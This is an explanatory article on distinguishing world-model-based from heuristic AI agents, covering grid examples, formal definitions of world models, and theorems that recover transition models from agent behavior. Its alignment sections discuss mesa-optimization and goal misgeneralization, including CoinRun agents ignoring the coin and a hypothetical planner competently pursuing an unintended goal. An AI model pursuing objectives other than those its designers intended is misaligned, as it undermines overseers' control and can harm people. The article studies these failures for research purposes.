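# Telling apart world-model-based and heuristic implementations of the same behavior

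## The same behavior from two kinds of mechanism

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and produces actions. Examples include a chess program, a robot vacuum cleaner, and a neural network that steers a character through a maze. Two agents can choose the same action in every situation anyone has tried while using different mechanisms. One may use an internal model of its environment to work out where each action leads, while the other may apply stored rules that happen to give the same answers. The difference has no visible effect until conditions change, when it can determine whether an agent works at all.

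Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers built such models by hand. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Brooks and his opponents could read the programs they were arguing about, but nobody writes the program inside a trained neural network, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it contains a model.

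### A grid of nine cells

In a 3×3 grid with the goal in the top right corner, an agent starts in one of the other eight cells and moves one cell at a time. The first agent is a table with eight entries: "up" for the six cells in the lower two rows and "right" for the two remaining cells in the top row. The second agent is a planner that stores the grid's 12 connections between neighboring cells, searches them for a shortest route to the goal, and breaks ties in favor of "up". From the bottom left corner, for example, going up and going right both leave three more moves, so the planner goes up, as the table does. The two agents make the same move in all eight cells, so nobody could tell them apart by watching where they go.

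Adding a wall between the top-middle cell and the goal blocks the table's route from 6 of the 8 starting cells, because the table still leads up to the top row and then right. It succeeds only from the two cells directly below the goal. The planner succeeds from all 8 cells if somebody deletes the blocked connection from its store. Otherwise, it searches a map that still includes that connection and fails from the same 6 cells as the table.

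So a model doesn't guarantee good behavior, but it has to be corrected only once. The wall changes the best move in three cells (top-middle, center and middle-left). After one deletion from the model, the search finds all three new moves, while somebody has to rewrite three entries in the table.

In the textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give a larger example of a planner with an outdated model. Their agents learn a short path through a maze. After 1,000 time steps, the experimenters block that path and open a longer one, and the agents get no reward until experience corrects their models. In a second maze, a shortcut opens while the old route stays clear, and two of the three agents never find it. Their models don't contain the shortcut, so the more they plan, the less likely they are to step toward it.

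The eight-entry table covers only one goal. A table that covers every goal needs 72 entries, 8 starting cells for each of 9 goals, while the planner still uses the same 12 connections. A table that also covered every pattern of walls would need 72 entries for each of 4,096 patterns, or 294,912 in all, including some for goals that the walls have cut off. Such a table would act exactly as a fully informed planner does. For any finite list of situations, some table will match the planner's behavior, and a longer list only makes the table a more complex explanation.

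### Terms

A *policy* maps what an agent has observed, and any goal it has, to what it does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as a probability for each action given the task and the whole history of observations and actions. The environment's *transition function* gives the next state for each state and action, or a probability for each possible next state. On the open grid, the table and the planner have the same policy, but only the planner stores the transition function.

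*World model* is a looser term. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) describes the prevailing usage as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which states change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates work that uses such models mainly to understand the present situation from work that uses them mainly to predict the future. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) is stricter and counts an internal state only if it carries the consequences of actions. At the permissive end, Zhu notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. A definition that covers most of these uses is internal structure that represents the state of the environment, how actions change it, or both. Because this definition is so broad, any particular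 claim has to specify which of these is represented.

Jacob Andreas has proposed a ladder of models, which Melanie Mitchell (2025) illustrates with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. At the bottom is a lookup table of memorized answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows their relative positions tomorrow. A simulator can be used to work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier.

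A *heuristic* is a stored rule that links features of the situation to an action or a prediction without working out consequences. Mitchell's example is a network for classifying skin lesions that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training photographs. Every entry in the grid table is also a heuristic, but these are all optimal on the open grid.

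*Planning* means choosing an action by representing and comparing its future consequences; chess researchers tend to call it look-ahead. Two systems are *behaviorally equivalent* when they give the same outputs on every input in a stated set, usually the inputs that occurred in training. Equivalence depends on that set, so the table and the planner are equivalent on the open grid but stop being equivalent once a wall is added and the planner's map includes it. Inputs that occurred rarely or never in training are *off-distribution*.

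A neural network's weights are the numbers that training sets. Its *activations* are the internal numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a specific fact, such as the position of a box, from the activations. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. In activation patching, a common kind of intervention, the researcher replaces some activations with those from a run on a different input.

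Systems that behave the same but work differently inside also occur outside textbook grids. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then patched every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest set that carried the running answer. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also built a pair of noisy systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording from a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

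These differences in circuit size and wiring show that networks trained in the ordinary way can reach perfect accuracy through different mechanisms. They are not evidence that some of the networks model a world while others follow rules.

Which of several equivalent mechanisms a network uses can also matter. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. Their weights and internal representations can drift continuously while the output stays fixed, but the resulting networks differ in how sensitive they are to noise and in what a linear probe can decode from them.

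### A formal definition, and what it leaves out

The most careful attempt to define when a network contains a world model comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They open with the illustration of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera, the observation function α, turns the room into an input. The network turns the input into motor commands. Now cut the network at some intermediate layer, so that a first part f₁ computes the activations Z at the cut and a second part f₂ computes the commands from them. Let M be a simplified floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The activations contain M as a world model if there are two functions, φ₁ from the room to the plan and g from the activations to the plan, such that

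φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the room.

In words: reading the plan off the activations gives the same result as reading it off the room. The function g is a probe.

As it stands, this condition is far too easy to satisfy. If g can be any function and M can be whatever g returns, every network has a world model. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ₁ to be simple. Often g has to be linear, and φ₁ has to be something a person could describe. This requirement also answers a long-standing worry about probes, which Mitchell raises in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*: a powerful enough probe can compute the state from a copy of the input, and the computation is then wrongly attributed to the network.

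Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function reads M directly from the input. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that if one number is recorded from an n-dimensional system at each step, then under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive readings contains a faithful copy of the full system, so finding that copy inside a network reveals little about the network. A model is "emergent" only if no comparably simple function reads M from the output. A network whose task is to report the sentiment of a text will represent sentiment, so that representation is not emergent.

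None of this requires the network to use the model. One part of the activations might contain a perfect floor plan while f₂ uses only the other part. Li and colleagues call a model causally complete if its value determines the whole output, and causal if it determines some aspect of the output that varies. Their example is a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracks the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron does not determine the next character, so it is causal but not causally complete.

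This definition is good but covers only half of the subject, the state of the world. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the other half, the effects of actions, to future work. In the grid example, the state is the agent's current cell. Both agents receive it as input, so both represent it, and neither counts as having learned it. The planner's 12 connections are the same on every input, so they give a probe nothing that varies with the agent's position. The definition therefore leaves out the one difference between the agents that mattered when the wall went up.

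Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, supply a condition for the other half. Write T for the true transition function, r for the map from true states to the network's internal representations, and T̂ for the network's own rule for updating those representations. The model is faithful if

T̂(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a)) for every state s and action a,

and if r never gives two different states the same representation. Predicting internally and then stopping must match letting the world move and then looking. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider apply this to systems that have an explicit dynamics module, so they know where to find T̂. For a network without such a module, finding anything that plays the role of T̂ is a large part of the work.

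### Four questions

"Does it have a world model?" now breaks up into four questions, and a single system can get different answers to them.

1. Does the system represent the state of the environment?
2. Does it represent the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state?
3. Does its output depend on those representations?
4. Does it compare alternative courses of action before choosing?

Three more agents on the grid show how the answers can differ. The first ignores everything it observes and always plays "up, up, right, right", which reaches the goal from any cell of the open grid. The second uses the original table and also stores the 12 connections in memory, but never reads them. The third sees only its starting cell, so it uses the connections to track its position after each move and looks up the next move in the table. Before the wall is added, all three succeed from 8 of 8 cells,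 as the original two do. The last column gives their success after the wall is added and the blocked connection is deleted from any map they have.

| Agent | Represents the state | Represents the dynamics | Output depends on | Compares alternatives | Success after the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | No | No | Neither | No | 2 of 8 |
| Table | Yes | No | State | No | 2 of 8 |
| Table with unused map | Yes | Yes | State | No | 2 of 8 |
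| Table with position tracking | Yes | Yes | Both | No | 2 of 8 |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes | 8 of 8 |

We therefore can't answer any of the four questions from success on the open grid. Even if the answer to each of the first three were yes, that would not have been enough to predict success after the wall.

Task success and accurate prediction don't always go together in trained systems either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of agent on simple control tasks, including CartPole, where a moving cart has to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. They measured how closely the representation an agent predicts some steps ahead matches the one it forms when those steps happen, with 100% being a perfect score. One version of an agent called TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 earned by a version that received the exact physical state. But its predictions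 30 steps ahead scored 5.0%, compared with 83.4% for the other version. A version of a different agent, LeWM, scored 94.4% on prediction but earned a reward of only 195.

Other explanations could account for parts of this. Thirty steps are too few for a complete swing-up, so LeWM may not stay accurate for as long as the planning requires. TD-MPC2 may hold predictive information in the parts of the network that choose and evaluate actions, which the measure does not cover. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider appropriately present their results as counterexamples from deliberately easy environments. One counterexample is enough to show that high reward does not guarantee an accurate dynamics model.

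An accurate representation of the state also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In another test, the same researchers gave a planner the true state of CartPole but added noise to the simulator it planned with. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but predictions and reward both got worse.

The fourth question is the most demanding, and definitions of planning differ on whether they ask it at all. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, do ask it. On their account an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They wrote the definition for agents that come from model-free learning, which derives a policy or action values from reward, with no transition function given in advance and none that the training explicitly fits. Older definitions presupposed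 an explicit model and so ruled such agents out from the start. (Learned optimization, in which training produces a network that runs a search of its own, is a closely related idea.)

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a weaker criterion. It counts a feature inside a language model as planning if the feature encodes a later word and also influences the words before it, and as improvisation if the feature acts only immediately before its word appears. This usefully tests both representation and causal influence. But a model could pass with one intended word and no rejected candidates, so the test doesn't answer the fourth question.

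### Mixtures

Each agent discussed so far has used either a world model or heuristics, but real agents may combine the two. In an appendix, Li and colleagues point out that trained networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so in practice the paper's conditions hold only approximately. A network that meets them approximately could be combining a world model with assorted heuristics. Li and colleagues think many networks may do this, and cite the networks that predict legal moves in Othello. They suggest treating a world model that fits approximately as a partial explanation of the behavior. Mitchell suspects that people also combine world models and heuristics.

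An agent that mixes the two mechanisms can look like either one, depending on what is measured. Suppose a grid agent follows the table until it hits a wall, then deletes that connection from a stored map and searches the map from then on. After the wall is added, the agent still reaches the goal from all 8 cells, as the informed planner does. But from the center it first moves up, hits the wall and comes back down, so it needs five moves where the planner needs two.

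An agent can also plan at one time and act at another. In Dyna-Q, one of Sutton and Barto's algorithms, an agent keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. It updates the table from both real experience and experience simulated with a learned model. When it has to move, it usually takes the action with the highest entry. In a maze with 47 states, the agent took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal behavior without simulated steps, and three with 50 simulated steps for every real one. Sutton and Barto call learning from simulated experience planning because they define planning as any process that uses a model to improve a policy. Bush and colleagues, who are concerned with planning at the moment of decision, would call the same agent's choice of move a lookup. Other designs store something between a model and a table of action values, such as the successor representation,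 a summary of which states tend to follow which.

A world model may cover only part of an agent's world. Li and colleagues call a world model local if their conditions hold for a restricted set of situations. They cite a language model that tracked the state of a small domain described in English, but there was no evidence that the same structure explained anything about how it handled other text. They speculate that a local model is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

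## How the two kinds come apart on unfamiliar inputs

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their designers intend. Alignment researchers care about mechanism because nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training judges a network by its outputs on the inputs it samples, not by how the network arrives at them.
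2. Several mechanisms can therefore pass, as both the table and the planner would on the open grid.
3. On other inputs, these mechanisms can give different outputs.
4. A set of rules will then tend to break down, while a planner may go on planning competently toward a goal that nobody intended.

It is hard to quarrel with the first three steps. The fourth makes the argument alarming, and it is much less secure.

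*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), contains the best-known version. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an explicit internal objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded.

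Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the blue doors, fail to get anywhere, or navigate skillfully to the red objects. In the last case, its "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not", which is now called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this might be worse than ordinary failure because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

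### Would training produce a planner?

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to think that it might. One is diversity. Suppose a task comes in N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget P of "optimization power", counted in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can spend this budget on tuning rules, but then it has to divide the budget among the variants. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) on building a search procedure that supplies x bits afresh in every variant. Each variant then gets

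(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and training is supposed to favor the x that makes this largest. Take P = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x². With 10 variants the best x is 5, and tuned rules supply 997.5 of the 1,002.5 bits. With 100 variants the best x is 50, and the rules supply only 75 of 125. With 1,000 variants the whole budget should go into search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that each variant needs its own rule. If one rule works for many variants, training doesn't have to divide its budget N ways, and the argument for search is weaker.

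The other reason is that training methods tend to favor simple solutions. A program that solves mazes is shorter than a list of every turn through a long maze, so training with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might produce a general maze solver even if it only used one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues make these claims tentatively. In 2019 they expected most existing models to be networks of tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Search takes time at every decision, so any pressure for fast answers makes it less likely. Training also proceeds by small improvements, so it may never produce a search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve performance.

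A blog post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, disputes the compression argument. Human programmers value short programs because their time is expensive, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation. In the post's example, this is 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Evaluating each candidate plan uses computation that could have run better rules, and a shorter description doesn't free up any of it. The post makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomized mazes. Much of the research on planning uses mazes and similar puzzles, where finding a planner would be weak evidence that training produces planners elsewhere.

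In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the post defines search too narrowly, as the evaluation of many candidates. Wentworth uses the word for any general method that takes a problem and returns a solution, and notes that people solve hard problems mostly through subproblems and analogies. The dispute is partly about what "search" means, but a method that never compares consequences would not be planning in the sense defined earlier, however general it is.

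A network could also fall between the two kinds by using heuristics learned from search. A chess grandmaster with one second to move probably relies on pattern recognition shaped by years of slower calculation. The moves resemble the results of a search, although little or no searching takes place at the time. Similarly, the game-playing program AlphaZero includes a network that learns to imitate the results of the program's own search. We can't tell from theory alone which of these mechanisms a given network has.

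### Agents that stay capable and miss the goal

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

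"Run to the end" could mean moving right or heading for the final wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent ran straight through. The network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and is used to guide training. Its estimate peaked just before the wall, so a planner that chose its moves using the critic's estimates should have stopped there or turned back. The experiment is therefore evidence against that kind of planner, but not against a planner with some other objective.

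In this game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

More recent work shows that 2% is not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when too few levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any average within ε of the best, and α is no larger than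 ε, then it can stop at this agent. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training did produce agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals in two tasks, and about 1% in a third.

Another method trained the agent on the levels where it fell furthest short of the best achievable score. In a maze where the cheese usually sat in one corner, a 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough with this method. It was less effective in a more complex task, where one version performed worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable score badly.

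The largest recent study of this kind is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and color in small mazes, in many cases changing the target object halfway through training. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. Although training had not fixed these choices, a model that assigned each object a single score correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

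Shape usually counted for more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze agent trained to reach a yellow line: when offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. One agent's preference is therefore not a reliable guide to another's. Consistent preferences also don't show that an agent plans, because an agent that added up points for shape and color and moved toward the object with the higher total would have them too.

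Current robot controllers often fail more crudely. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several such models score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models after moving the objects. Two models' success rates fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and the third's fell to zero at about 0.4. The arms reached for the old location. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood, and when they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup.

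Newer controllers still have this weakness. One described in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded on 93.00% of tasks with reworded instructions but only 18.05% with moved objects. A controller could do well on the reworded instructions by merely replaying its training movements, since *RageVLA* (2026) points out that this works when the layout and the task stay the same. RageVLA's controller receives the positions of objects as an input, and its performance declines far more slowly as they move. Changing the positions it receives also changes what it does, which is good evidence that it isn't simply replaying movements, but not evidence of planning.

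An arm that reaches for an empty spot may be incompetent, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents also went to where the object used to be, but they crossed levels they had never seen to get there, while the arm repeated a familiar movement.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by goal-seeking or by a fixed rule from observations to actions. On a 20×20 grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that efficient paths to the wrong place came from a goal-seeker, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered until they hit a familiar route. Because the test uses only behavior, it can't establish that anything inside the agent represents a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that they have not demonstrated mesa-optimization.

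### Competence without search

One experiment uses a maze that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and it earns a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the test had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

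This behavior looks like that of a planner whose goal is to collect keys. Barnett argues in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that a small network could produce it without search, by following the wall when no key is in sight and moving toward a key when one is. Barnett is describing a possible network, and Langosco and colleagues did not examine the internals of their trained agents to see whether they work this way. The agents that moved toward the inventory display seem to follow such a rule, but a planner that mistook the display for part of the maze would have done the same.

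Another of Barnett's examples, in *Malign generalization without internal search*, is a lunar lander that follows only three rules. It was trained with red landing pads, and it adjusts its thrusters according to whether red ground lies to the left, to the right or directly below. If a crater is painted red and the pad blue, the lander will guide itself competently to the crater.

These examples show that the fourth step is false as stated, because rules don't always break down on unfamiliar inputs. An agent that follows rules can move skillfully but end up in the wrong place, and wall-following works in many mazes the agent has never seen.

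Hubinger replied that such examples are simple, and that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seem to require optimization, but admitted to being "pretty uncertain" about this. The reply is a conjecture about future systems, and neither side measured how capable a large collection of rules can become. Another coauthor of the 2019 paper was happy to drop the claim about search. On this view, the important point is that an agent's goals can differ from its training reward, however the agent works internally.

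Barnett thinks the mechanism still matters for choosing a remedy. Researchers who plan to make AI safe by finding and checking the objective inside a network will have trouble if the network has no explicit objective. This seems correct, and it is a better reason to study mechanism than the claim that only planners are dangerous.

A commenter on Barnett's first post gives the example of a prisoner who reads and socializes for most of the day but spends an hour working on an escape. A guard should still worry about that hour. Likewise, showing that heuristics explain most of what a network does would not rule out planning in the situations that matter.

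### Planners that fail

Planners can also be incompetent, like the grid planner with an outdated map. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, searches ahead using a model learned from experience. The model predicts rewards and good moves instead of the full next state. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on three simpler tasks and compared their models' predictions with what really happened. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the less accurately its model predicted the outcome.

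Normally, a learned policy steers MuZero's search toward promising moves. The researchers removed this guidance, so the search treated all moves alike. They also replaced MuZero's separate value estimates with random play inside the model, so the search had to rely on the model alone. It then failed completely in Lunar Lander and in the Atari game Breakout. In a version of CartPole it had some success, but far less than the same search with the true dynamics. The games were unchanged, but the search now considered unfamiliar plans, including ones that the model gets wrong and that the learned policy normally steers it away from.

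Some planners generate intermediate targets that may be unreachable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects this error to both kinds of failure, because judging a target well requires knowing whether the agent can reach it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner that predicts states with one learned model and scores them with another. Better predictions would ordinarily make the planner more competent, but this could make matters worse if the scores are systematically biased, because the planner would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

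| Mechanism | Incompetent | Competent at the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The grid table, which keeps walking into the new wall | Barnett's key collector, which gathers keys it can't use |
| Planner | MuZero's search without guidance, in the tests by He and colleagues | A planner with accurate predictions and biased scores |

All four cells have examples, but the evidence for some is weaker than for others. The mechanisms of the grid table and MuZero are known because people built them in. The key collector and the biased planner are hypothetical. No one has shown, by examining its internals, that any trained network in this section belongs in the right-hand column.

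A single failure is therefore weak evidence about mechanism. It favors planning over rules only to the extent that planners are more likely than rules to fail that way, and nobody knows those rates for trained networks. A second, well-chosen test can rule out some explanations, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun. But that test helped identify where the agent was heading, not whether it was planning or following a rule, since either could make it move right.

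## What can be proved from behavior alone

One failure reveals little about mechanism, but someone who can set an agent any task and watch its first move can learn much more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can recover the transition function of its environment from its choices, without access to its internals. They offer the result as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behavior doesn't require a model.

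### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. P is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees which state it is in and doesn't choose at random.

A goal specifies a set of target states or actions and when they must occur, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. An either-or goal has several lists, and the agent needs to complete only one. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each is to work.

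Two numbers describe the agent's competence, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. On every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time on such a goal, an agent with δ = 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

For Richens and colleagues, a world model is a model of the dynamics: an estimate P̂ of each transition probability. They prove that the agent's policy determines such an estimate, with an error of at most

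|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.22 at n = 10 and 0.065 at n = 100. Raising the failure rate δ to 0.5 increases the bound at n = 100 to 0.092, but for any δ below 1, a large enough n makes the bound arbitrarily small. Where P is 0 or 1, as on the nine-cell grid, the bound is zero and the method recovers the transition exactly. Rare transitions are harder to recover. If P = 0.01, the bound at n = 100 is 0.014, which is larger than P, so an agent can meet the condition without having learned that the transition is possible.

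### Two bets

The extraction method offers the agent a choice of two bets about one transition. In both, the agent has to go to state s and take action a, N times in all. It wins the low bet if at most k of these attempts lead to s′, and the high bet if more than k do. The agent chooses the low bet by taking action a as its first move, or the high bet by taking some other action, b, so its first move reveals which outcome it is betting on.

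With P = 0.7 and ten attempts, the chances are as follows:

| k | Chance of winning the low bet | Chance of winning the high bet | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | High |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | High |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Low |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Low |

An optimal agent flips from high to low at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. This matches P partly by luck, because ten attempts can only give an estimate in tenths, and the agent would also flip at 7 if P were 0.72. A less competent agent may flip early or late. With δ = 0.5, it could flip at 6, 7 or 8.

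To derive the error bound, let k* be the value at which the agent flips, and let X be the number of attempts that lead to s′.

1. At k* − 1 the agent still chose the high bet, so its chance of winning that bet was at least 1 − δ times its chance of winning the low one. The two chances add up to 1, so the probability that X is at least k* must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).
2. X has mean NP and variance NP(1 − P). By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, the probability that X is t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). Together with step 1, this puts k* at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations above the mean. The agent's choice of the low bet at k* gives the same limit below the mean.
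3. Dividing by N gives |k*/N − P| ≤ √(P(1 − P)/(N(1 − δ))). Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action and one for the result, and the first move uses one more. So n = 2N + 1, and substituting for N gives the theorem.

The agent never has to play the bets out. Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome yields the whole transition function.

The same questions can reveal a false belief. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the method returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. The grid planner with the outdated map would bet that the blocked connection was still open.

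### Trying it out

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents trained on each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

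| Goal depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Past a certain depth, deeper goals stop reducing the error, probably because the remaining error comes from the agent's own estimates. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. An estimate of a 20% chance from 100 tries is off by about 3 percentage points on average.

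Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. This is encouraging for using it on real agents, which are rarely competent at everything.

But these agents were model-based. Each of them fitted a transition function and planned with it, though the extraction method had no access to this model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test the more interesting case of an agent produced by model-free learning.

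### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that cares only about the result of its next move puts no limit on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for every such goal. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

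Even a short-sighted agent's policy contains some information about the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who starts out treating all possible transition functions as equally likely. If there are n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal for some reward gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. With nine states and four actions, that is 18 bits. The result holds even if only one step counts, provided that the agent might start in any state.

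The two results are compatible because they differ in how they treat environments where two actions have exactly the same effect. Harwood and colleagues' observer assigns these environments probability zero, while Richens and colleagues need only one of them to rule out a guarantee.

Eighteen bits are far too few to determine 288 independent transition probabilities, but they are exactly enough to specify the policy, which is one of four moves for each of nine states. A table of moves therefore contains all of this information, and Harwood and colleagues sensibly make no claim about the form of any internal model.

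### Uneven, random and unsighted agents

A single failure rate for all goals is a strong assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent is suboptimal and chooses its moves only from the current state and the goal, then no failure rate δ below 1 holds at every depth. The guarantee of unlimited accuracy as n grows therefore doesn't apply to such agents. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember their progress through a list of sub-goals, which long goals usually require.

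Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, so that incompetence in one part of the environment doesn't invalidate the guarantee in another. The agent chooses between betting on exactly r successes and betting on exactly r + 1. With ten trials, an optimal agent's choices locate the transition's probability P to within 0.045. The procedure needs the true value of P to issue a certificate, so it can only certify what an agent knows about an environment whose transition probabilities are already known.

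*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other assumptions. It first allows the agent to choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin over every pair of bets always gets at least half the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing. The bound is also weaker, at roughly 0.11 instead of 0.065 for P = 0.7, δ = 0 and a depth of about 100.

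Cifuentes also finds simpler bets that work for deterministic agents. The agent chooses between betting on r successes in a row and betting on some number of failures in a row. If P = 0.7, an optimal agent will bet on three straight successes (34%) over a single failure (30%), but will bet on the single failure over four straight successes (24%). Those two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

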